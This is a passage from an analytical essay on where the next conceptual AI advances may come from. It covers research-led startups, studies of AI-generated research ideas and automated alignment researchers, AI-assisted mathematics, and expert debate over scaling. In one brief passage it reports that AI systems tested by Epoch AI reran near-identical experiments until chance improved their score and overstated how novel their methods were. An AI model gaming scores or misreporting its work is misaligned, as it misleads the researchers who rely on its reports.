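Three of the best-funded bets are missing from the table because they have no published research to compare. The largest is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded in June 2024. It has raised $8 billion over three funding rounds according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), or more than $7 billion according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The higher figure is equivalent to $160 million for each of its about 50 staff. SSI had released no model, paper or demonstration by late November 2026.

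Nvidia put in $5 billion of this in July 2026, after what SiliconANGLE describes as rare access to SSI's secret research. The investment is some evidence in SSI's favour, because Nvidia has experts who can judge such work. But Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI will use, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that Nvidia will probably get its money back through those sales. Earlier investors seem to have known less. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported in 2025 that they had been given only limited insight into the research.

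Globes also reported expectations about SSI in the absence of results. In August 2026 it said that Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, expected the company's first model within days, and that unnamed experts believed SSI had found a way for models to update their weights while reading. Three months later, no model had appeared. SSI has not said what its method is, so the only fair test for now is whether it publishes one that other laboratories can reproduce.

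Fortune (2026) reported in January that David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, had left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* puts the company's first funding round at $1.1 billion, with the British government's Sovereign AI fund among the investors. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, partners at the investment firm Sequoia, describe a system that learns everything from its own experience: "No pre-training. No imitation." AlphaGo Zero is a good precedent, since it outplayed the versions that had studied human games. But Go has exact rules and a definite winner, and most real problems have neither. Ineffable would succeed if an agent that had never seen human text or demonstrations learned useful skills in several settings where nobody could write a perfect scoring rule.

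Flapping Airplanes is betting that models can learn from far less data. NeuronFeed's *Flapping Airplanes* reports that the company raised $180 million in its first round at a valuation of $1.5 billion and keeps its research directions secret. Its founders call their approach brain-inspired but not brain-constrained, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *Flapping Airplanes on the future of AI*. A clear test would be to train a model on, say, a hundredth of the text that a standard transformer needs to reach the same error, then check whether the advantage holds as both models get bigger.

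### What a few famous cases can show

Radical Ventures, which invests in such companies, counts more than 40 new research-led AI startups that together raised $40 billion in three years, and calls OpenAI and Anthropic "the existence proofs". Their success shows that a new laboratory can reach the frontier, but not how likely that is. If each of 40 startups independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Someone could later cite a winner as proof that the strategy works, even though 38 of the 40 would typically have failed.

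The earlier cases in the table have the same bias, since people still discuss them because of their success, cost or famous founders. Others are largely forgotten. Geometric Intelligence, which the psychologist Gary Marcus co-founded to help machines learn from fewer examples, published little about its method before Uber bought it in 2016, and Uber closed the resulting laboratory in 2020. Outsiders can't tell whether the idea was wrong or just never properly tested, which matters more to future researchers than what happened to the company.

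Private valuations are no substitute for published results. (Roughly) Daily reproduces an article from *Science* about the Stanford study of AI companies worth over $1 billion, most of which had never led a paper. It also reports that study co-author John Ioannidis was the first to publicly question why the blood-testing company Theranos had published no peer-reviewed research. Theranos had raised hundreds of millions of dollars on a technology that did not work.

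The current firms are also too young to count as failures. DeepMind took about three years to produce its first Atari paper, and OpenAI took more than four to reach GPT-3. AMI is about a year old. The older cases show what is possible and suggest how it happened. DeepMind, for example, is good evidence that a small group with an unfashionable goal can change the field. But five cases, chosen because people remember them, are not a sound basis for judging whether startups produce more new ideas per attempt than universities do.

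### Why a small firm might find what a large one misses

A startup has no existing product to protect. Google had published both generative pre-training and the transformer by 2017, but OpenAI was the first to combine them into GPT. Large companies can also lose the freedom to choose their research when a rival launches a product. Dubach quotes Hassabis telling the Guardian that he would have left AI "in the lab for longer and done more things like AlphaFold".

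A shared conviction can keep people working on a method through years of poor results. Research on neural networks needed that persistence, but the same conviction can keep people working on a bad method. Numenta stayed with its theory while deep learning overtook it, and OpenAI did well partly because it was willing to drop its robotics work. Large companies have sometimes been patient too. Meta paid for LeCun's work on world models for years, and Silver spent more than a decade at DeepMind.

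Small firms also face commercial pressure. Vicarious moved into industrial robots, and Sakana now builds AI systems for Japanese banks. Globes reports that investors are pressing even SSI, which promised to avoid product cycles, to show progress towards a launch.

Lack of compute limits some ideas more than others. FutureSearch forecasts that by the end of 2028 SSI will have about 0.29 gigawatts of computing capacity, Ineffable 0.16 and AMI 0.028, while OpenAI's Stargate project is heading for about 10. AMI can test a small JEPA on one GPU, but it would struggle to find out whether the idea's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's seems to have done. AMI also has competition from Google DeepMind, which IBM notes is spending heavily on world models. FutureSearch expects AMI to be the last of six new laboratories to produce a leading model, with a median forecast of 2039, but acknowledges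 that its measures would barely register success with a method so unlike a language model.

Being acquired can give a startup the compute it lacks. Google gave DeepMind chips and years of funding that DeepMind would have struggled to get elsewhere. But a buyer may want the people more than the idea, as seems to have happened with Vicarious. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025 and, after SSI refused, hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross.

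Large companies can also get a share of a startup's results without buying the startup. Nvidia has invested in SSI, AMI and Ineffable. Google, its parent company or its venture fund has invested in SSI, Ineffable and Flapping Airplanes. If one of these startups finds the next important idea, a large technology company will probably already own part of that startup.

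## Tests of AI systems as a source of new ideas

The next important idea could also come from an AI system. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems, and in at least one case the system seems to have supplied the central idea. AI systems' documented successes in AI research are smaller. They have improved training methods and found useful components, mostly by building on ideas that people had published, but none has yet produced a conceptual advance comparable to the transformer. They work best when a computer can score each attempt, and they are worse at deciding which ideas are worth trying.

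### Research ideas before and after testing

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language researchers to each propose one project on better ways to prompt language models. A system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed projects on the same topics. A program then rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide who had written them, and 79 researchers scored them. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel than the experts', though perhaps slightly less feasible. The AI system generated 4,000 ideas per topic to find its best ones, but all except about 200 were near-duplicates of others.

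In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same team then tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours on it. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. New reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

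| Measure | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's scores fell significantly more than the experts' on every measure. Its final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that reviewers overrated the AI's ideas on paper, but it doesn't establish that the experts' ideas were better. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than current models. Every project also had to be about prompting and take no more than three months, so neither side could have proposed anything like the transformer.

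### Automated researchers with a score to improve

More recent systems can test their own ideas. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again.

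Each benchmark measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these results, so a method that closed 40%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks would score (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05)^(1/3), or 20%, compared with an ordinary average of 28%. This made it hard for a method to score well overall if it did well on only some of the benchmarks.

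For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. They produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from made no difference.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from their results, while the researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts. By chance alone, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 2.6 standard deviations above their average. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. However, the winning methods still worked on larger models and on a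 benchmark that the agents had never seen.

Most of the agents' methods came from existing research. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods extended a published technique by training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95% used preference learning, mostly DPO. Chen and colleagues also ran two agents that had to convince an AI judge that their methods were novel. Their winning methods were rated much more novel than the experts' ideas, but in a broader test of behaviour one did much better than the usual approach and the other did worse. The agents can evidently move away from the literature when required to, but novelty alone didn't make a method better.

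### Research without a fixed score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a task closer to ordinary research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for chips. The researchers who had written those papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

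A lack of ideas doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The agents suggested directions much like those the original authors had taken, and one paper got 3 out of 4 for originality. But they tested these directions on small or artificial datasets, mistook the weak results for real findings, and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions. Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Still, in dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either.

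The most direct test of invention comes from Epoch AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each system had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. Sol achieved 35% of the paper's improvement on a generous reading, but only 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Its method also seems to have been copied from earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

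Both systems also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and exaggerated how new their methods were. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still didn't match it, so part of the difficulty was making the idea work. Reinventing one particular paper's method on demand is a narrow test, and many human researchers would also fail it.

### Choosing between proposals

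Researchers also have to choose which ideas deserve months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this skill in AI models with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, and the models had to pick the one in each pair that the researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

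The human figure depends on careful selection. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements they felt sure of, and to 77% when the test kept only pairs with a large difference in score. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought both the researchers and the models needed more time and resources.

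Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs were part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suspect that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it. That might be easy to fix, and they expect future models could close the gap.

The next models didn't close the gap. In November 2026, Sarah Wang published a rerun of the test, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, in which two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test has 92 pairs, so a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the results can't rank these models reliably. But they show no sign of improvement, even though models got much better at other things during those months.

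TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether the experts were right. Nobody carried out the proposals, and conference reviewers have a poor record of predicting which papers will matter. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

### Who supplied the ideas in mathematics

Mathematics gives a clearer test of whether an AI system was right, because people or a computer can check its proof. It is often harder to find out where the proof's central idea came from.

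**The unit distance conjecture.** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 3 × 3 grid of points, for example, has 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, so that for any fixed δ above zero it eventually stays below n^(1+δ). The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the conjecture, and that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Although the question was Erdős's, the model seems to have found the answer, which makes this the best evidence among the four cases here that an AI system can have an important new idea.

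**Matrix multiplication.** Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ operations. Mathematicians had spent decades reducing the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-discovered method with an exponent of 9/4, and in November an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Andreas Maier described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026). With an exponent of 9/4, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method. OpenAI credits AI with the proof, though the AI had decades of human work to draw on.

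Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so a faster method could in principle make training cheaper. But vitalik.eth.limo's *What AI math is like* (2026) points out that most recent AI-discovered algorithms are too slow to use at any practical size. If a new method needed a billion times as many operations per step as the old one, it would be faster only when n^0.75 exceeded a billion, where n is the number of rows in the matrix. That requires more than a trillion rows, while matrices in language models typically have thousands or tens of thousands.

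**Elliptic curves** are curves of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all of its solutions in fractions, apart from a finite number. The record was 29 until August 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that they used an unreleased version of Claude and a fairly simple prompt. Others have since reached 32.

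People supplied the central idea behind the new curves, and AI made the search much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that all the new curves came from a technique that the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which slices a particular surface to find promising curves. The number theorist Andrej Dujella told the magazine that AI is now a real participant in the search, but that the crucial object was "constructed by a human two decades ago". Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, has since found other useful surfaces. Mathematicians involved in the search see no sign that any person or machine has the new idea needed to settle whether ranks have a limit. Dujella's record page, *Rank ≥ 32*, credits one of the rank-32 curves to Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Li, without mentioning AI.

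The **Navier–Stokes equations** describe the flow of fluids, and a famous problem is whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof for a fluid with no outside force, which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). They had used AI heavily,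 so even if Buckmaster is right about the method, it isn't clear how much of it came from people, and checking a proof by computer doesn't show who came up with it.

### AI-discovered methods used to train AI

Automated searches have contributed components to leading AI systems for years. In 2017 Google researchers searched for better versions of the curve f that each unit in a network applies. Their program combined simple mathematical operations into candidate curves, trained small networks with them and kept the best, x·σ(x), where σ is the smooth curve from the backpropagation example. Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 use this curve inside the SwiGLU function. Other researchers had already published it, but the search drew attention to it.

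Two later searches at Google are better examples of discovery. One, published in 2021, found that transformers train more efficiently if each unit outputs the square of its input when the input is positive, and zero otherwise. Nvidia has since used this function in its Nemotron models. The other, published in 2023, produced Lion, a rule for updating weights, which Google adopted to predict clicks on advertisements. People chose the building blocks for both searches and simplified Lion before publishing it.

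Language models now do much of this kind of search. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) has a language model propose changes to a program, runs each version and builds on the best. It produced a 23% speedup in one calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their total training time by 1%. This saving is documented, but it is an engineering advance rather than a fundamental idea.

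There is less evidence that AI has invented methods for training whole models. Kirgis and colleagues note OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Sol's role doesn't appear in OpenAI's 81-page document about the models, so outsiders can't tell whether Sol contributed ideas or only labour.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar but more detailed test. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best data brought the model to 65% on a test of good behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples, which is impressive, but the rules did not allow it to propose new training methods. Companies may be using AI-discovered methods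 that they haven't published.

### Why checkable answers don't settle the matter

When a computer can check the answer, a system can succeed even if nearly all its attempts are wrong. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one success.

Without a way to test ideas, someone has to pick the right one in advance. Suppose that one of 1,024 ideas is good, and a judge compares them in pairs, keeping the better-looking one each time. The good idea has to survive ten rounds. A judge who is right 60% of the time, like Fable 5 on TASTE, would end up with it only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), while one who is right 77% of the time would end up with it 7% of the time. Real judgements aren't independent, but small differences in accuracy clearly add up over many comparisons, and even experts need experiments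 to find the good ideas.

AI research falls somewhere between these cases. A system can test a new design by training a small model and measuring its error, but a search that keeps only the best scores could discard important ideas. It could reject an idea like attention, which at first scored below the established translation system, or methods that help only at a scale too expensive to test thousands of times. People also have to decide which scores are worth improving, as frmsaul (2026) notes in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*. Giving instructions to one general model, for example, changed what researchers wanted to measure.

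The mathematical results, though, involved more than trial and error. Nobody had disproved Erdős's conjecture in 80 years, although any mathematician could have checked a disproof. The disproof is therefore good evidence that AI can find new ideas once someone has asked a precise question, but weaker evidence that it can choose the question.

### Is the gap closing?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is quickly catching up with human experts in designing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research problems and had a separate agent write all the code, so that the results depended on the choice of experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best expert's score at about a thirtieth of the cost, and the expert used 2.3 times as much computing time (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Measured by computing time, the leading models have doubled their efficiency about every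 three months since December 2025. Measured by final scores, however, they have kept to an older, slower trend, doubling about every 15 months.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, also reports progress. Models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and they are improving on tasks that are hard to score. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that failed the open-ended tests by Kirgis and colleagues and by Owen and Bye, so those results may already be out of date.

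In both of these studies, people still chose the problems. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, assessed models' research questions and study designs separately in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to come up with better questions. Political economy is very different from AI research, but the TASTE rerun also suggests that judgement is improving more slowly than technical skill.

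Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found a different weakness. They gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but matched its specific approaches much less well. This is useful evidence about whether AI can anticipate what researchers will do. But the scoring rewards ideas that people were about to have anyway, so a model that proposed something as unexpected as the transformer might score poorly.

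## What experts expect to produce the next advances

In a survey published in March 2025, about three-quarters of the AI researchers surveyed doubted that scaling up current methods would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning here AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Researchers agree far less about what would. Some well-known researchers expect a new principle of learning. Steven Byrnes, the physicist at Astera, thinks a small group could find an algorithm like the brain's and run it on a gaming chip. Others expect AI systems to supply the missing ideas. Nearly all the people making these predictions have a company, a job or a research programme that benefits if others believe them.

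### Surveys of researchers

The survey was part of a review by AAAI, the field's main scholarly society. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 475 people took part, 53% of them from North America and 67% mainly from universities. Another 19% worked in companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. More than 60% thought a system with human-like reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, meaning it would use explicit rules and logic as well as learned weights.

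Probably far fewer than 475 people answered the question about scaling. AAAI (2025) let respondents choose their topics, and only 31% of them, or about 147 people, answered the questions on embodied AI. If the scaling question also had 147 answers, random error on a figure of 76% would be about seven percentage points either way, so the majority doesn't look like a result of chance. Who chose to answer matters more, because most university researchers can't train the largest models and so have some reason to hope that size isn't enough.

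The questions about embodiment, or having a body, were the most relevant to whether neuroscience would help. Of those who answered them, 80% agreed that it is useful to learn about embodiment from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy, and 35% thought artificial evolution was a promising route. But as AAAI warned, people who choose to answer questions about embodiment are more likely than most to think it matters.

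In an earlier survey, in 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues questioned 480 language researchers. More than four in five expected companies to produce the most widely cited work of the next ten years, but this forecast was only about citations, and companies already led in those. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in language processing, far fewer than the respondents had guessed would hold that view. About 60% expected research on language or the mind to inspire at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030.

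The surveys and panels of autumn 2026 reveal less about where ideas will come from. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the conclusions of a 12-person panel led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks that good new data is running short and that scaling has become too expensive. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. One member, Sara Hooker, runs a startup that is betting against scaling. The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

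Some of the AAAI answers now look more accurate than others. The weaknesses The Decoder lists from the review include long-term planning, continuous learning and memory for events. Planning looks like much less of an obstacle now that AI agents have produced the Navier–Stokes proof, while the criticism about continuous learning has held up better.

It is hard to say whether the 76% have since been proved wrong, because AAAI didn't define "current AI approaches". OpenAI had announced its reasoning model o1 only about six months before the survey came out. Someone who counted such models as a current approach would see the results of 2026 as a success for scaling, while someone who counted them as a new idea could say that scaling alone was not enough.

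### The case for scale and refinement

The usual historical argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that Richard Sutton published in 2019. He argued that over 70 years, general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs that tried to encode what grandmasters know. The same happened in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

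Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. If the price halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much computation after ten years. A method that can use the extra computation improves without any new insight, while a method that relies on knowledge written down by experts improves only as fast as they can add to it. Researchers keep being tempted to use human knowledge because it often helps in the short run.

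Sutton chose cases that supported his argument, as writers of case histories tend to. He predicts that the ideas that last will be those whose advantage grows with compute, and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues fit that prediction well. He doesn't claim that ideas are unimportant. Search and learning were ideas, and so was the transformer. His essay doesn't discuss who will come up with the ideas that last.

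Leaders of frontier laboratories make the stronger claim that few new ideas are needed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called a version of this the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. It holds that progress depends much less on clever details than on compute, plenty of varied data, long training and a training objective that keeps producing gains as models grow. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Both men run companies that must persuade investors to pay for enormous data centres. But they have also seen unpublished results that would show if scaling had stopped working, so their confidence is some evidence for the claim.

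Google DeepMind is less committed to one answer. Demis Hassabis has said that scaling might be enough, but that one or two more breakthroughs may be needed. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026), who also works there, describes four routes from AGI to systems far beyond it: larger models with more data, shifts to a new technology, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves itself. In Genewein's view, these routes can reinforce one another.

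Even if scaling stalled, frontier laboratories might produce the next idea. They employ many of the people who had the last few, and they could move staff and chips from larger training runs to finding a replacement for scaling.

### The case for a new principle

Ilya Sutskever helped build AlexNet and the GPT models, so his doubts about scaling carry more weight than most. In a 2025 interview he divided recent history into an age of research until 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and a return to research with much bigger computers. His main complaint was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and a person to a student who practises for 100 hours and has the better career. He also argued that a company can prove an idea without the largest computer, because AlexNet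 needed only two chips and the experiments behind the transformer needed no more than 64. This view suits his position as head of SSI, which has far less compute than OpenAI.

Yann LeCun objects that text contains too little about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about twice as much data as the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train the smallest Llama 3, which come to about 6 × 10¹³ bytes at about four bytes each. But most of what reaches the eye is repetitive, and children born blind learn to reason well. The calculation is also a better argument for training on video, which the large companies already do, than for any particular new design.

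Another of LeCun's arguments, that a language model's errors compound over long answers, has held up poorly. If a model has a small chance e of going wrong at each token, the chance that an answer of n tokens is entirely right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and almost zero for 10,000. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often notice their errors and go back, and in 2026 they produced correct proofs that would be practically impossible if the formula applied to them.

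Sutton is on this side too, which surprises people who know only his 2019 essay. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver argued that systems trained on human text will be limited by what humans know, and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Sutton regards this as another case of the bitter lesson, because human text is a form of human knowledge. On this reading, language models rely on human knowledge much as chess programs with hand-written rules did. A defender of language models can reply that predicting text is a general learning method, and that reinforcement learning on checkable answers already gives the models experience of their own. Sutton and Silver have since joined companies that depend on their argument being right.

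All three men have invented or helped to prove important ideas, but their past success is a weak guide to whether they will be right about the next one. Sutskever's best-known success, for example, was in scaling. They also disagree about what is missing. Sutskever stresses generalisation, LeCun a model of the physical world, and Sutton learning from experience, so evidence for one proposal only weakly supports the others.

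### Byrnes and the small group

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) makes the most extreme forecast about who could find the next idea. He expects that language models will never reach AGI, by which he means AI that can do things like found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He thinks intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet.

Byrnes concludes from the human cortex that an important algorithm has yet to be found. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers. He thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts with random connections and can learn vision, language, engineering or how to run a business. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, and little of that evolved after humans separated from chimpanzees. Yet the same brain design later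 produced farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors had needed. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the layers work, but no simulation based on them does anything very useful.

He guesses that it would need about one consumer gaming chip, even for training, and a thousandth of the training compute of the language models of 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 540 billion weights × 780 billion tokens). A typical academic researcher's four chips could do a thousandth of that in about 18 days. He also guesses that going from a system that seems irrelevant to one far beyond human ability would take between zero and 30 person-years of work, or at most three years for a team of ten.

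An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm already. Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare when there is a lot of money to be made, but gives examples including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859 that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. A proof found with AI settled it in November 2026. The 167-year wait is consistent with his point about hard problems, but AI's role in the proof casts some doubt on his prediction that language models would help find the new algorithm only in the way that software libraries and search engines do.

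LessWrong commenters raised other objections to *Foom & Doom 1*. One pointed out that several alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, perform about as well as it does but not clearly better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replied that these designs may share a limitation because they share an overall approach. A commenter who had modelled other parts of the brain thought the cortex might do much the same thing as a transformer, in which case AGI could be a language model with some extra parts. Others doubted that the brain's algorithm is simple, since parts of it may form only as the brain grows.

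One reader who replied supported Byrnes on timing but not on the size of the computer. The reader estimated the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about 120 times the figure above and close to what training GPT-3 took. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025, and the reader expected it to cost $30,000 by 2030. Many more groups can now afford experiments on that scale. Still, the reader thought that this and similar reasons alone should not put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25%.

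Researchers would probably understand the algorithm partially before they understood it completely. If it were as powerful as Byrnes thinks, even a partial version should do something impressive, and large companies would notice and copy it, as they did with the transformer. Byrnes answers that so little work separates the first impressive result from the finished system that others would have no time to react. However, the estimate of 30 person-years is a guess, with no comparable case to support it.

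Byrnes describes himself as a safety researcher who focuses particularly on brain algorithms, so his work matters most if he is right. But he has no product to sell, and he says he hopes people looking for the algorithm fail until there is a plan for making it safe. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, a later conversation prompted by the progress of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, he still expected brain-like AI to be a different kind of system.

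### The Stanford panel on universities and neuroscience

Researchers at Stanford had a milder version of this argument in October 2024, at a meeting of the university's neuroscience institute. Huckins reports in *The co-evolution of neuroscience and AI* that the two main speakers took unexpected sides. Dan Yamins, who works in psychology and computer science and belongs to the institute, said that AI doesn't need the latest findings about the brain and that the two fields can develop separately. James Landay, a computer scientist, thought the brain, which runs on 20 watts, might inspire algorithms that use less energy. Surya Ganguli, speaking on the institute's podcast, hoped AI could learn to use data better. People look for information they lack by reading about unfamiliar subjects or asking questions, whereas language models train on whatever text they are given, much of it repetitive.

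Yamins's doubts are more persuasive because he was arguing against his host's interest. He may also have less to lose than most by expressing them, because he values neuroscience mainly as a way to understand the brain and treat its diseases.

The Stanford researchers agreed more about universities. The psychologist Jay McClelland thought a shortage of compute could push researchers towards good questions, such as how to make models small enough to understand. Laura Gwilliams, also a psychologist, said academics are freer than company researchers to ask why a system works. As professors, they have an interest in defending academic research, but the case histories give their view some support. The LSTM came from a student's analysis of why recurrent networks failed, and DPO came from a closer look at the mathematics of a method companies were already using.

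### Leaving the search to AI

Many people in AI now expect the next ideas to come from AI itself. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) fairly summarises the forecast that AI systems will probably do most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years, and that this feedback will greatly speed up progress. The introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), a sceptic's essay, says belief in such a take-off is widespread among researchers and entrepreneurs.

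Whether the feedback speeds up or fades depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the first advance takes 12 months and each advance doubles the speed of research. If each is 1.5 times as hard as the last, the second takes 12 × 1.5/2, or 9 months, and the third takes less than 7. If each is three times as hard, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Nobody has measured which case applies to conceptual advances. Barnett found that the compute behind new training methods has grown, which could mean that ideas are getting harder to find or just that budgets are bigger.

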